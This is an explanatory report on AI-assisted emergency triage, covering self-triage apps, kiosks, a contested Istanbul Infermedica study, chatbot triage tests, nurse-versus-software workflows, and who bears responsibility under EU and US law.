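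#### Why the Turkish app called so many patients urgent

Önler and colleagues published their app's rules, so readers can see where its errors came from. The patient picks one of 11 complaints. The app asks yes-or-no questions about the most serious signs first, and the first "yes" sets the category. In the pathways for pain, a patient who answers "no" to all of these questions rates their pain from 0 to 10 on a slider. A score of 8 or more gives category 2, 5 to 7 gives category 3, 1 to 4 gives category 4, and 0 gives category 5.

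The pain slider started at 5, and patients could confirm that score without moving it. Of the 411 patients with a recorded pain score, 108 had a 5, more than twice as many as had any neighbouring score. Some of them presumably never moved the slider and were rated "urgent" by default.

Nausea and tiredness are not on the app's list. Mrs Alder could choose abdominal pain as the nearest match and answer "no" to the early questions. The app would then put her in category 3 if she left the slider untouched, or category 5 if she truthfully moved it to 0.

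Mrs Alder might well have chosen "Other" instead, as 970 of the 3,244 people who registered did. Önler and colleagues excluded those 970 from the analysis. They also included only patients whom a triage nurse had already screened and whose vital signs were stable. Mrs Alder's readings would have passed that screen, but the app's results don't cover people who arrive in obvious danger. The app under-triaged 11.5% of patients aged 60 or over, nearly twice the overall rate.

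#### Using these ratings to run a queue

The app rated 1,902 patients as category 2 or 3 and the other 372 as less urgent. Doctors put 75 of the less urgent group in category 2 or 3. If a hospital sent only the patients the app rated as category 2 or 3 to the nurse, the nurse would assess 16% fewer patients, but one in five of those held back would be urgent by the doctors' rating.

Over-triage is also a problem when the ratings are used only to order the line, which is the safer option. If the software in the invented department flagged 84% of patients, as this app did, instead of 14%, flagged patients would wait about 10 minutes instead of 3.6, and the rest would wait about 48 minutes instead of 18. An urgent patient whom the software missed would wait three times as long as she would without it, because nearly everyone who arrived after her would go ahead of her.

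### Whether kiosks save time

The review's only randomised trial tested check-in kiosks, which alert staff that a patient has arrived but do not rate the patient's urgency. Among 3,561 patients at a Canadian hospital, staff identified new arrivals four minutes sooner with the kiosks. Times to triage and to a physician did not change significantly after adjustment for the number of patients triaged.

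Other results look better but come from weaker designs. Lammila-Escalera and colleagues report that median time to triage was 15 minutes shorter with eTriage at the two British departments. They also describe an analysis of American survey data in which patients at departments with check-in kiosks reached a physician in less than half the time. *The use of kiosks to improve triage efficiency in the emergency department* reports 44% lower odds of waiting more than 15 minutes in a similar analysis. Replacing a clerk with a kiosk is unlikely to halve the wait for a doctor, and departments that buy kiosks may also have more staff or newer buildings.

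A review at a large London department reportedly found that nurses' assessments were 14% shorter with eTriage. In the invented department, a cut of that size would more than halve the average wait for triage. This could be pre-screening's largest benefit, and it would depend only on the nurse having less to type, even if the score were wrong. But although Lammila-Escalera and colleagues call the London review independent, they cite eConsult's own case studies for it.

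eConsult's *eTriage benefits for Emergency Departments* also advertises that 100% of patients are assessed within 15 minutes, up from 75%. If completing the tablet counts as an assessment, that figure could rise without a nurse seeing anybody sooner.

### The Istanbul comparison of Infermedica with two triage scales

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a far larger effect. The study covers 18,000 adults who came to a state hospital in Istanbul over 23 days in October and November 2024. Nurses triaged 6,000 with the Emergency Severity Index, 6,000 with the Manchester system and 6,000 with Infermedica, a commercial program that asks about symptoms and estimates urgency.

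The nurses operated the program, so this is not a test of patient self-triage. They entered the patient's age, sex, medical history, one to three symptoms and, when available, vital signs. The program asked follow-up questions and recommended a colour category. This could be either an AI-first display or automatic assignment, because Boğa calls the output advice but also writes that staff applied each method strictly by its protocol, and gives no count of overrides. The nurses must have known which system they were using, and the paper describes no blinding of the treating doctors.

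| Result | Infermedica | Emergency Severity Index | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait for a physician | 15.0 minutes | 25.1 minutes | 34.9 minutes |
| Complications in the department | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Patients classed as "poor risk" | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |

After adjustment, the odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester Triage System and 39% lower than with the Emergency Severity Index. Infermedica uses the 61% figure in its marketing. If the figure were correct, it would be the strongest evidence for letting software rate patients first.

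There are good reasons not to believe it. The paper describes a computer that randomised patients, but repeatedly calls the design observational. It also says the algorithm picked the 18,000 from eligible visits in the hospital's records. The paper doesn't explain how patients could be picked from records after their visits when a nurse must choose a triage system as they arrive. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the last visit, and waived consent because the study involved no intervention beyond standard care. But standard care at this hospital is a three-colour scale, which none of the three groups received.

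The third row of the table shows a more serious problem. Boğa defines "poor risk" by vital signs, symptoms and the need for immediate treatment, and applies the same definition to all three groups. Randomly allocating 6,000 patients to each group would give nearly equal shares of poor-risk patients, but the Manchester group had twice as many as the Infermedica group. Either the Manchester patients were sicker from the start, which could explain why more of them died, or the classification depended on the triage system. The study also excluded patients with unstable vital signs or a need for immediate lifesaving treatment. This should have left few poor-risk patients, but the paper reports 2,404.

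The number of deaths is also hard to believe. The odds ratio and its confidence interval (0.39, from 0.32 to 0.47) imply very roughly 150 deaths in the Infermedica group and more than 350 in the Manchester group. About 6% of the Manchester patients would then have died before leaving the emergency department, even though the study excluded the most unstable patients.

Several other numbers in the paper need explaining. Satisfaction scores averaged exactly 9, 8 and 7 out of 10 in the three groups, and every score fell within one point of its group's average. The standard deviations were about 0.82, which is what the group averaging 9 would produce if equal numbers of patients gave 8, 9 and 10. That is strange for thousands of patients in a crowded department. Two physicians reviewed 300 charts per group for triage errors, but the paper gives Infermedica an error rate of 0.93%, which would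 be 2.8 charts. It also gives counts out of 6,000 instead of 300. The study includes almost as many patients aged 76 to 85 as aged 26 to 35, although Istanbul has far more people in the younger group.

Boğa acknowledges that the study can't establish cause and that staff may have been enthusiastic about a new tool. Those cautions are fair but too mild. A hospital should give the mortality result no weight until someone independent has checked the raw records.

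### ChatGPT Health and people deciding whether to go in

Some pre-screening happens at home. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) had asked it 960 questions for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. As mentioned earlier, they found that it under-triaged more than half of the emergencies in the test.

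The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and blood results. They then varied four details in each version: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the scenario included an anchoring remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. This gave 16 combinations for each of the 60 versions, or 960 cases in total. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers.

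ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of the 64 emergency cases. But those 64 came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The asthma answers listed a raised carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. ChatGPT Health under-triaged none of 128 extra cases of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. The errors are therefore good evidence of a weakness with emergencies that are still developing, but they give little reason to think it would miss half of all emergencies.

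Anchoring remarks affected the advice only in borderline cases, where physicians accepted either of two levels. The advice shifted in 32 of 240 answers with such a remark and in 8 of 240 without one. Of these 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the advice given after a remark was still at a level the physicians accepted. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

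In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a second team, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), questioned the headline figure. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so they gave the same 60 vignettes, without the added remarks and obstacles, to six other language models. The models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes 17% of the time with the original prompt, 50% when they answered patient-style messages in free text, and 21% when they answered the same messages with a single letter. In all the free-text errors, the model advised same-day care, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many answers also told the patient to check something first and go in if it was abnormal, which a single-message test cannot follow up.

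Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the opposite effect of format in an earlier experiment with a different asthma case. GPT-5.2 was right in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter and in 25 of 25 when it answered freely. The forced letter is artificial for a chatbot used at home, but a tablet in a waiting room has to produce one category, so the forced-answer tests are closer to how a hospital would use such a model.

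The vignettes test advice about whether a person should leave home, so none of this measures how a system would sort an emergency department's queue. A triage nurse cannot choose "within 24 to 48 hours". If Mrs Alder followed such advice, no nurse could override it because she would not reach one.

### A chatbot that follows flowcharts

*ChatGPT Health* composes its own advice, but a language model can instead be made to follow rules that doctors have already approved. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built at the University of California San Diego around 100 self-triage flowcharts from the American Medical Association. The first of its three parts compares the patient's opening sentence with all the flowcharts, shortlists ten and picks one. The second decides whether each reply means yes, no or neither, and moves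 along the flowchart only if the reply is clear. The third words the next question.

The prototype picked the right flowchart for 84.7% of 2,000 opening sentences and handled 99.1% of 37,200 replies acceptably, with asking again counted as acceptable. No patients took part, and language models wrote all the sentences and replies. The models wrote the opening sentences from descriptions of the flowcharts, which probably made matching easier than it would be with a patient who says she feels "drained".

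The two percentages measure separate steps. The prototype would choose the right flowchart and follow it without a wrong turn about 80% of the time (0.847 × 0.991⁶) if the flowchart took six replies and errors were independent. The test didn't measure whether the resulting advice suited the patient. The prototype had the most trouble choosing a flowchart when someone mentioned related symptoms together, such as chest pain and breathlessness, which in combination often signal an emergency. It also misread brief replies more often than detailed ones (1.9% against 0.35%), and breathless patients are likely to give brief replies.

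Unlike a free-form chatbot, the system follows a flowchart that a doctor can read to find the question that caused an error. This helps a hospital fix errors but does not make them rare.

### What the NHS has yet to find out

England's health service already uses AI in parts of its triage, but RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* states that little is known about how it is used, what works well, or for whom. RAND Europe and the University of Oxford are running a rapid evaluation. Their questions include how well current systems work, whether they widen inequalities, and what monitoring should inform a decision to continue or stop using one.

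The evaluation concentrates on general practice and other first contact with the NHS, so it may not answer questions about emergency departments. Lammila-Escalera and colleagues also found little evidence in the kiosk studies on how long emergency triage takes with a kiosk, on adverse events, or on what happens to patients later. A hospital that installs tablets now has to collect most of this evidence itself.

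### Safeguards at the door and in the waiting room

The first safeguard is for a nurse to see every patient before they use the tablet, as the navigation nurse does in Birmingham. This catches people who are grey, gasping or confused, which no questionnaire can detect. It would probably not catch Mrs Alder, who only looks tired. The nurse could also ask one or two fixed questions, or order an ECG for older patients with nausea or sudden fatigue, but this would slow entry and many of the ECGs would be normal.

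The second is to let software move patients forward but never send them away or lower a nurse's rating. Moving one patient forward makes others wait longer, so the software must move only a few. In the Turkish study, the app put 43% of patients in category 2, compared with 14% for the doctors. Önler and colleagues suggest making patients set the pain slider themselves and raising the score needed to count as urgent, then retesting to check that the app doesn't miss more emergencies.

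With a time limit, a nurse would assess patients after a set number of minutes whatever their scores, so a stream of flagged arrivals could not delay the others indefinitely. The limit should run from when a patient walks in, because her details may not reach the nurse's list. Birmingham's procedure expects the transfer from tablet to hospital system to fail up to once an hour, which leaves a patient who has been told to sit down off the list. Receptionists have ten minutes to fix this and must enter her original arrival time. Taking vital signs within 15 minutes gives staff another chance to notice that someone is getting worse.

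Patients who can't use the tablet need another way to register without losing their place in the queue. *Use of Mobile Technologies to Streamline Pretriage Patient Flow* warns that under full self-triage, younger people who are comfortable with computers could jump ahead of older and frailer ones. The Turkish study excluded patients who could not use the tablet on their own or did not speak Turkish, so its error rates don't cover them. At University Hospitals Birmingham, these patients register at reception and appear on the nurse's screen with a score of 0. Staff measure their vital signs first, even before those of E-1 patients, because a score of 0 means their urgency is still unknown.

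## Who answers for a wrong triage decision

Suppose Mrs Alder walks in at 14:00 and collapses in the waiting room at 14:50. The hospital will review what happened, and her family may sue. The review and any lawsuit will start from the electronic record, and what it contains depends on whether the nurse or the software assessed her first.

The table shows her case in three placements. In the first two, the nurse suspects a heart problem when he examines her but accepts the software's level 3 rating.

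| | Nurse-first cross-check | AI-first display | AI pre-screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recorded judgement | Nurse, level 2, at 14:10 | Software, level 3, at 14:10 | Software, "less urgent", at 14:06 |
| Information behind it | The nurse's own questions, examination and measurements | The complaint, vital signs and history in the record | Her answers on a tablet |
| Next judgement | Software, level 3, then nurse, level 3, at 14:11 | Nurse, level 3, at 14:11 | None before she collapses |
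| Recorded disagreement | The nurse changed 2 to 3 | None | None |

The nurse-first record shows that the nurse had the right answer and gave it up within a minute of seeing the software's. The nurse with the AI-first display had the same suspicion and dropped it for the same reason, but his record shows only that he and the software agreed. With pre-screening, no nurse has rated Mrs Alder. A nurse called other patients ahead of her, but he was working from a list the software had sorted, under a rule managers had approved.

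A reviewer can reconstruct a triage decision only if the hospital keeps a record of which level the software displayed, when it displayed it, and which data and software version produced it. If the system stores only the final level, the reviewer can't tell whether the nurse saw the software's level first or worked alone.

### How a provisional rating can help or hurt the nurse

In the invented emergency department, the nurse-first cross-check misses 55 out of 500 urgent patients and the AI-first display misses 53.5, but the missed patients' records would look very different under the two workflows.

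With the cross-check, the nurse refuses a correct warning in 34 of the 55 missed emergencies and gives up his own correct rating in 6. He and the software both miss the other 15. A reviewer would therefore find a recorded disagreement in 40 of the 55 cases. With the AI-first display, the nurse refuses a correct warning in only 8.5 of the 53.5 missed emergencies. In another 30, he gives up a correct rating that he never entered. The reviewer would find a disagreement only in the 8.5 cases, and the other 45 would look like emergencies that nobody could have recognised.

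A hospital that wants to learn from its mistakes should prefer nurse-first records, but they are riskier for the nurse, because both changing his rating and keeping it can look negligent afterwards. A lawyer can ask why he abandoned his own judgement if he lowered a correct level 2 to level 3 to match the software, or why he ignored a warning if he kept level 3 when the software returned level 2.

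It is often unfair to accuse a nurse of ignoring a warning. In the hypothetical department, the software flags 940 patients whom the nurse rated non-urgent, and only 85 of those warnings are right. Refusing all of them would still be bad practice, because a missed emergency does far more harm than a needless escalation. But a reviewer looking into a patient's collapse sees the one refused warning that was right, not the ten or so similar ones that were wrong.

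The nurse can also use the same records in his defence. With the cross-check, they would show 54 urgent patients for whom he kept a correct rating although the software disagreed. A hospital could review a random sample of disagreements, including those that ended well, and tell staff beforehand how it will use provisional ratings. Without that assurance, nurses may start entering the level they expect the software to return, and the provisional ratings would lose their value.

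### What triage nurses report about responsibility

Two recent studies of triage nurses' views come from Shanghai. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 18 emergency nurses at two large hospitals, ten of whom had used AI triage software. These ten were allowed to change the software's rating when they disagreed with it, but no clear rule set the limits of that power. They also did not know who would be responsible if a patient was harmed.

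One nurse asked who would answer for a delay if staff strictly followed the system's prompts. Another was unsure whether the nurse or the AI should take the lead. A third wanted to know, before relying on the software, how it reached its judgements. Some of these worries were about future use, because eight of the nurses had never used such a system. Head nurses helped recruit the participants, so they may have been careful about what they said.

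Mao and colleagues suggest that junior nurses may follow the software in complex cases, while senior nurses hesitate to correct it for fear of a dispute. If so, the hospital would lose the corrections most likely to be right. But this is their interpretation, and they quote no nurse who described doing either.

Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine hospitals who had all used the same system for at least three months. The system recommends one of four triage levels. The nurse may accept, question or override the recommendation, and makes the final decision.

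The survey measured psychological safety, or how far nurses felt able to use, question or override the software, or report concerns about it, without fear of blame. Nurses who scored one standard deviation higher on this scale viewed the system about 0.4 standard deviations more favourably, after allowing for how well it fitted the work and how understandable its reasons were. Nurses with more favourable attitudes were also much more likely to intend to keep using it.

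Perceived risk, which covered clinical error, unclear law and professional accountability, was almost unrelated to attitude toward the system or intention to use it. It may have slightly weakened the link between the two, but the confidence interval for that effect included zero. Nurses may tolerate legal uncertainty if their department lets them speak up, but the survey can't confirm this because it collected all its answers from the same people at one time.

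Nurses' intention to keep using software also doesn't show how they use it. Two nurses might both intend to use the system every day, but one might override it whenever she sees fit while the other accepts every triage level it assigns because she fears blame. To tell them apart, researchers would have to match the survey answers with records of overrides and patient outcomes.

People who build AI triage software may see it differently from those who would answer for its use. Petrica, Marza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 151 health and technology professionals, starting from contacts in Romania. Even in the group most enthusiastic about AI, medical respondents expected substantially less benefit from it in triage than technical respondents did. Only 24 of the 151 worked in emergency medicine, so the survey is weak evidence about nurses.

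### A nurse who refused an order

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, disagreed with an alert. An ambulance had brought an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure to the emergency department, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who was directing the staff, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

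Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys were failing, and he feared the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is one nurse's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. It concerns treatment rather than a triage level, but it shows why the freedom to override software may be worth little by itself. The alert had triggered a protocol, and a senior colleague had told Hart to follow it, so objecting meant refusing that colleague. A less experienced nurse might have given in.

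### A trial of three ways to assign responsibility

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether telling doctors who is responsible changes their decisions. They randomised 105 licensed physicians on a Chinese online platform and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks.

Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination and rated their confidence. They then saw a diagnosis and reasons from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and could revise their answer if it differed from the model's. Every group made a diagnosis before seeing the model's, so the trial cannot compare the two orders.

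Three groups read a statement that divided responsibility between clinicians and the AI's developers, and saw a matching prompt before finalising their answers. In the full responsibility group, the physician alone was accountable. In the equal responsibility group, clinicians and developers shared accountability equally. In the dynamic responsibility group, the reminder of accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. A control group saw neither the statement nor the prompt.

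| Group (24 physicians each) | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic group was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Full responsibility made no detectable difference. The lower accuracy under equal responsibility could be due to chance, but that group's confidence was clearly further from its accuracy.

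The last column probably shows the gap between each physician's average confidence and the share of cases they got right, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means confidence matched accuracy. The dynamic group's 0.040 is too small to be an average of gaps measured case by case. These physicians were wrong in 28% of cases, so an average that low would require almost no confidence whenever they were wrong and near certainty whenever they were right. If the gaps reflect overconfidence, physicians in the equal group were about 88% sure on average and right half the time.

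Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than those in the other two groups, with no significant difference between equal and dynamic. If these two groups revised about equally often, the dynamic group must have been better at choosing when to revise. In the model of missed emergencies, that would mean a higher r (correct warnings accepted) without a higher s (correct ratings given up), which is what a triage department would want.

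There are reasons to wait for a larger trial. Liu and Wu don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right. If it did well on licensing questions, as one would expect of a recent model, physicians who followed it more often should have improved, yet the equal group had the lowest accuracy. The group sizes are also odd, because the simple randomisation Liu and Wu report would put exactly 24 people in each of four groups only about once in a thousand attempts. They specified their outcomes and analysis before collecting data, but registered the study as a trial only afterwards.

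The benefit may have come from the reminder to look again when the AI disagrees, rather than from the rule about responsibility. If so, the reminder might work just as well without mentioning accountability.

Even if the result holds, it comes from physicians diagnosing written cases online, with no patients waiting. Nobody in the trial could lose a licence or be sued, and a sentence on a screen does not change whom a court would hold liable. A hospital could still test a short prompt that appears only when the nurse and the software disagree. Liu and Wu warn that people may stop noticing such prompts. The hypothetical department would show one in nearly one in five visits, unless it limited them to cases that the software rated as more urgent than the nurse did.

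### What European law requires

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. This classification applies whether the nurse or the software assesses the patient first.

A nurse-first cross-check would probably not qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), which covers some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including software that only improves the result of a completed human activity. A vendor might argue that the cross-check fits this description because the nurse has already entered a rating, but its purpose is to change ratings while they can still affect care. The exemption also never covers software that profiles people, and EU data protection law defines profiling broadly enough to include predicting a person's health from their data.

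Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The article does not require providers to hide the output until the nurse has entered a rating. A warning about over-reliance in the training material may therefore partly meet the rule, although the experiments with wrong advice give little reason to think that a warning alone protects anyone.

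The hospital is the "deployer", and Article 26 gives it duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must tell workers before introducing the system, and tell patients that the system helps make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a patient who believes such a decision harmed her health can ask the hospital to explain the software's role in it.

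The hospital must also keep any automatically generated system logs it controls for at least six months. That minimum may be too short, because a lawsuit can begin years later. The logs also may not include a provisional rating.

These high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Triage software may also be a medical device, in which case the hospital and vendor will need advice on which date applies to which duty.

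The Act regulates how companies supply AI and how hospitals use it, but who compensates Mrs Alder is still mostly a matter of national negligence law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so she may also have a claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused her injury. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

### What American law requires

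In the United States, the first legal question about triage software is whether it counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016. In its nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets that exemption.

Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns. It must work from ordinary medical information. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

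Triage software probably fails the last of these. The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. In a public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), agency staff added that automation bias increases when people must act urgently.

Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't define "time-critical". A vendor could argue that choosing between levels 4 and 5 isn't time-critical. That argument is weakened by the fact that the software rates everyone who arrives, including people having heart attacks, and nobody knows beforehand which patients need urgent care. The guidance's examples weaken it too. In the transcript by Innolitics, *2026 FDA Guidance*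 (2026), the regulated devices include software that detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm, and software that uses ECG reports and blood results to identify possible heart attacks.

Where software sits in the workflow can also affect whether it counts as a device. One routine set of vital signs generally isn't a pattern, so software that rates Mrs Alder once at the desk may pass the first criterion, but a background monitor that analyses her pulse and oxygen every hour would fail it. Software that gives recommendations to patients instead of professionals also meets the definition of a device, and this would include a tablet that advises patients where to go.

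A nurse-first cross-check may not solve the problem of independent review. It gives the nurse his own judgement to compare with the software's, but no more time to examine how the software reached its answer. Even if the FDA regulates a product, that does not settle who is liable when a nurse follows its recommendation, because claims against nurses and hospitals mostly fall under state malpractice law.

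Federal law also separates triage from the examination that follows. The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 requires Medicare-participating hospitals with emergency departments to offer a medical screening examination to anyone who comes to the department and asks for care. The examination is meant to find out whether the person has an emergency condition. If so, the hospital must stabilise or properly transfer them.

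Triage sets the order in which clinicians see patients, so it does not normally count as this examination, whether a person or software does it. The hospital must designate who is qualified to perform the examination. If a tablet rated Mrs Alder as non-urgent and the hospital sent her to a pharmacy on that basis, the hospital would probably have broken the law. If the tablet only put her too far down the queue, the law would be less clear, and her claim might rest mainly on negligence.

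### Whether the nurse's sign-off settles the matter

When asked who is accountable, hospitals tend to name the clinician. Hart's hospital told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" its teams' judgement, and Kaiser Permanente told the magazine that decisions remain with care teams. In triage, the clinician's decision is the nurse's final entry. Whether it is fair to hold the nurse responsible for that entry depends on whether he had the time, information and authority to make a different one.

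Time is the hardest to provide. At the busy desk in the queue example, spending an extra half-minute per patient to examine the software's reasons would more than double the average wait. The nurse can review each recommendation properly or keep the queue short, but not both, and he doesn't control how many nurses are on shift. A hospital cannot reasonably rely on careful review as its safeguard unless it staffs the desk to allow time for it.

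The nurse also needs to know what the software leaves out. TriageGO does not use a patient's medicines, and its thresholds are secret. A nurse who knows that it ignores medicines can allow for Mrs Alder's beta blocker himself. If nobody told him, he may assume that the software has already done so, and whoever trained him shares the responsibility. He cannot correct for a secret threshold. During pre-screening he has not yet seen the patient, and if he enters a correct level 2 after a long wait, he is not responsible for the wait.

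A triage nurse's authority may be narrower than "final decision" implies. Most hospitals with TriageGO, for instance, let the nurse move only one level from its recommendation. Elsewhere the limits may be informal. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American he estimated that about half of the alerts from his hospital's monitoring team were false alarms. Hospital policy still required staff to check every alert, even if they disagreed with it or thought another patient needed them more, and this took nurses away from patients they already knew were at high risk.

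None of this excuses a nurse who had time, a clear warning and full freedom to act, but did not look up from the screen. A review should establish whether those conditions held before it judges the entry. If the nurse never asked about pain in the jaw or arms, he may have to explain why. If a queue rule kept Mrs Alder from him, managers should answer for the rule. If the software performed worse on older women than the vendor had disclosed, the vendor should answer for that, and so should the hospital if it never tested the product on its own patients.

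### Why the nurse should still carry professional responsibility

Only the nurse meets the patient, which is a reason to hold him responsible for the rating, even if it may seem kinder, given these limits, to hold the software or its manufacturer responsible. He can see that she is grey, ask another question, or check on her in the waiting room. A company that receives an incident report weeks later can do none of this. In the Canadian records, nurses' corrections matched patients' outcomes better than the computer's ratings did, which suggests that triage nurses can make good use of seeing the patient in person.

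Nurses who lose this responsibility could also lose authority. A hospital that no longer expects a nurse to answer for a triage level has less reason to let him change it, and his job could shrink to collecting data. Patients would lose out too, because a family like Mrs Alder's will want to talk to someone who can explain what he saw and why he made his decision.

Shared responsibility carries its own risk if nobody specifies who does what. In Liu and Wu's trial, the physicians who shared responsibility equally with the AI side had the widest gap between confidence and accuracy. The trial's problems make this result only suggestive, but Liu and Wu offer the plausible explanation that people may check less carefully when they think someone else is checking too. However, physicians with full responsibility did no better than those in the control condition, so threatening nurses with more blame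 is unlikely to make them more accurate.

A workable division would leave the nurse responsible for assessing the patient, using the available information, and voicing any disagreement. The hospital would answer for staffing, queue rules, limits on overrides and the choice of software. The vendor would answer for defects and for problems it failed to disclose. A hospital can write this division into its procedures, but those procedures cannot remove a patient's legal rights or bind a court.

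Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals consider protecting nurses who follow the rules in good faith when the AI later proves wrong. If this protection covers only nurses who accepted the software's triage level, it gives nurses a reason to abandon their own correct ratings, because agreeing protects them even when it endangers the patient. The protection should also cover a nurse who assessed the patient properly, overrode the software and turned out to be wrong.
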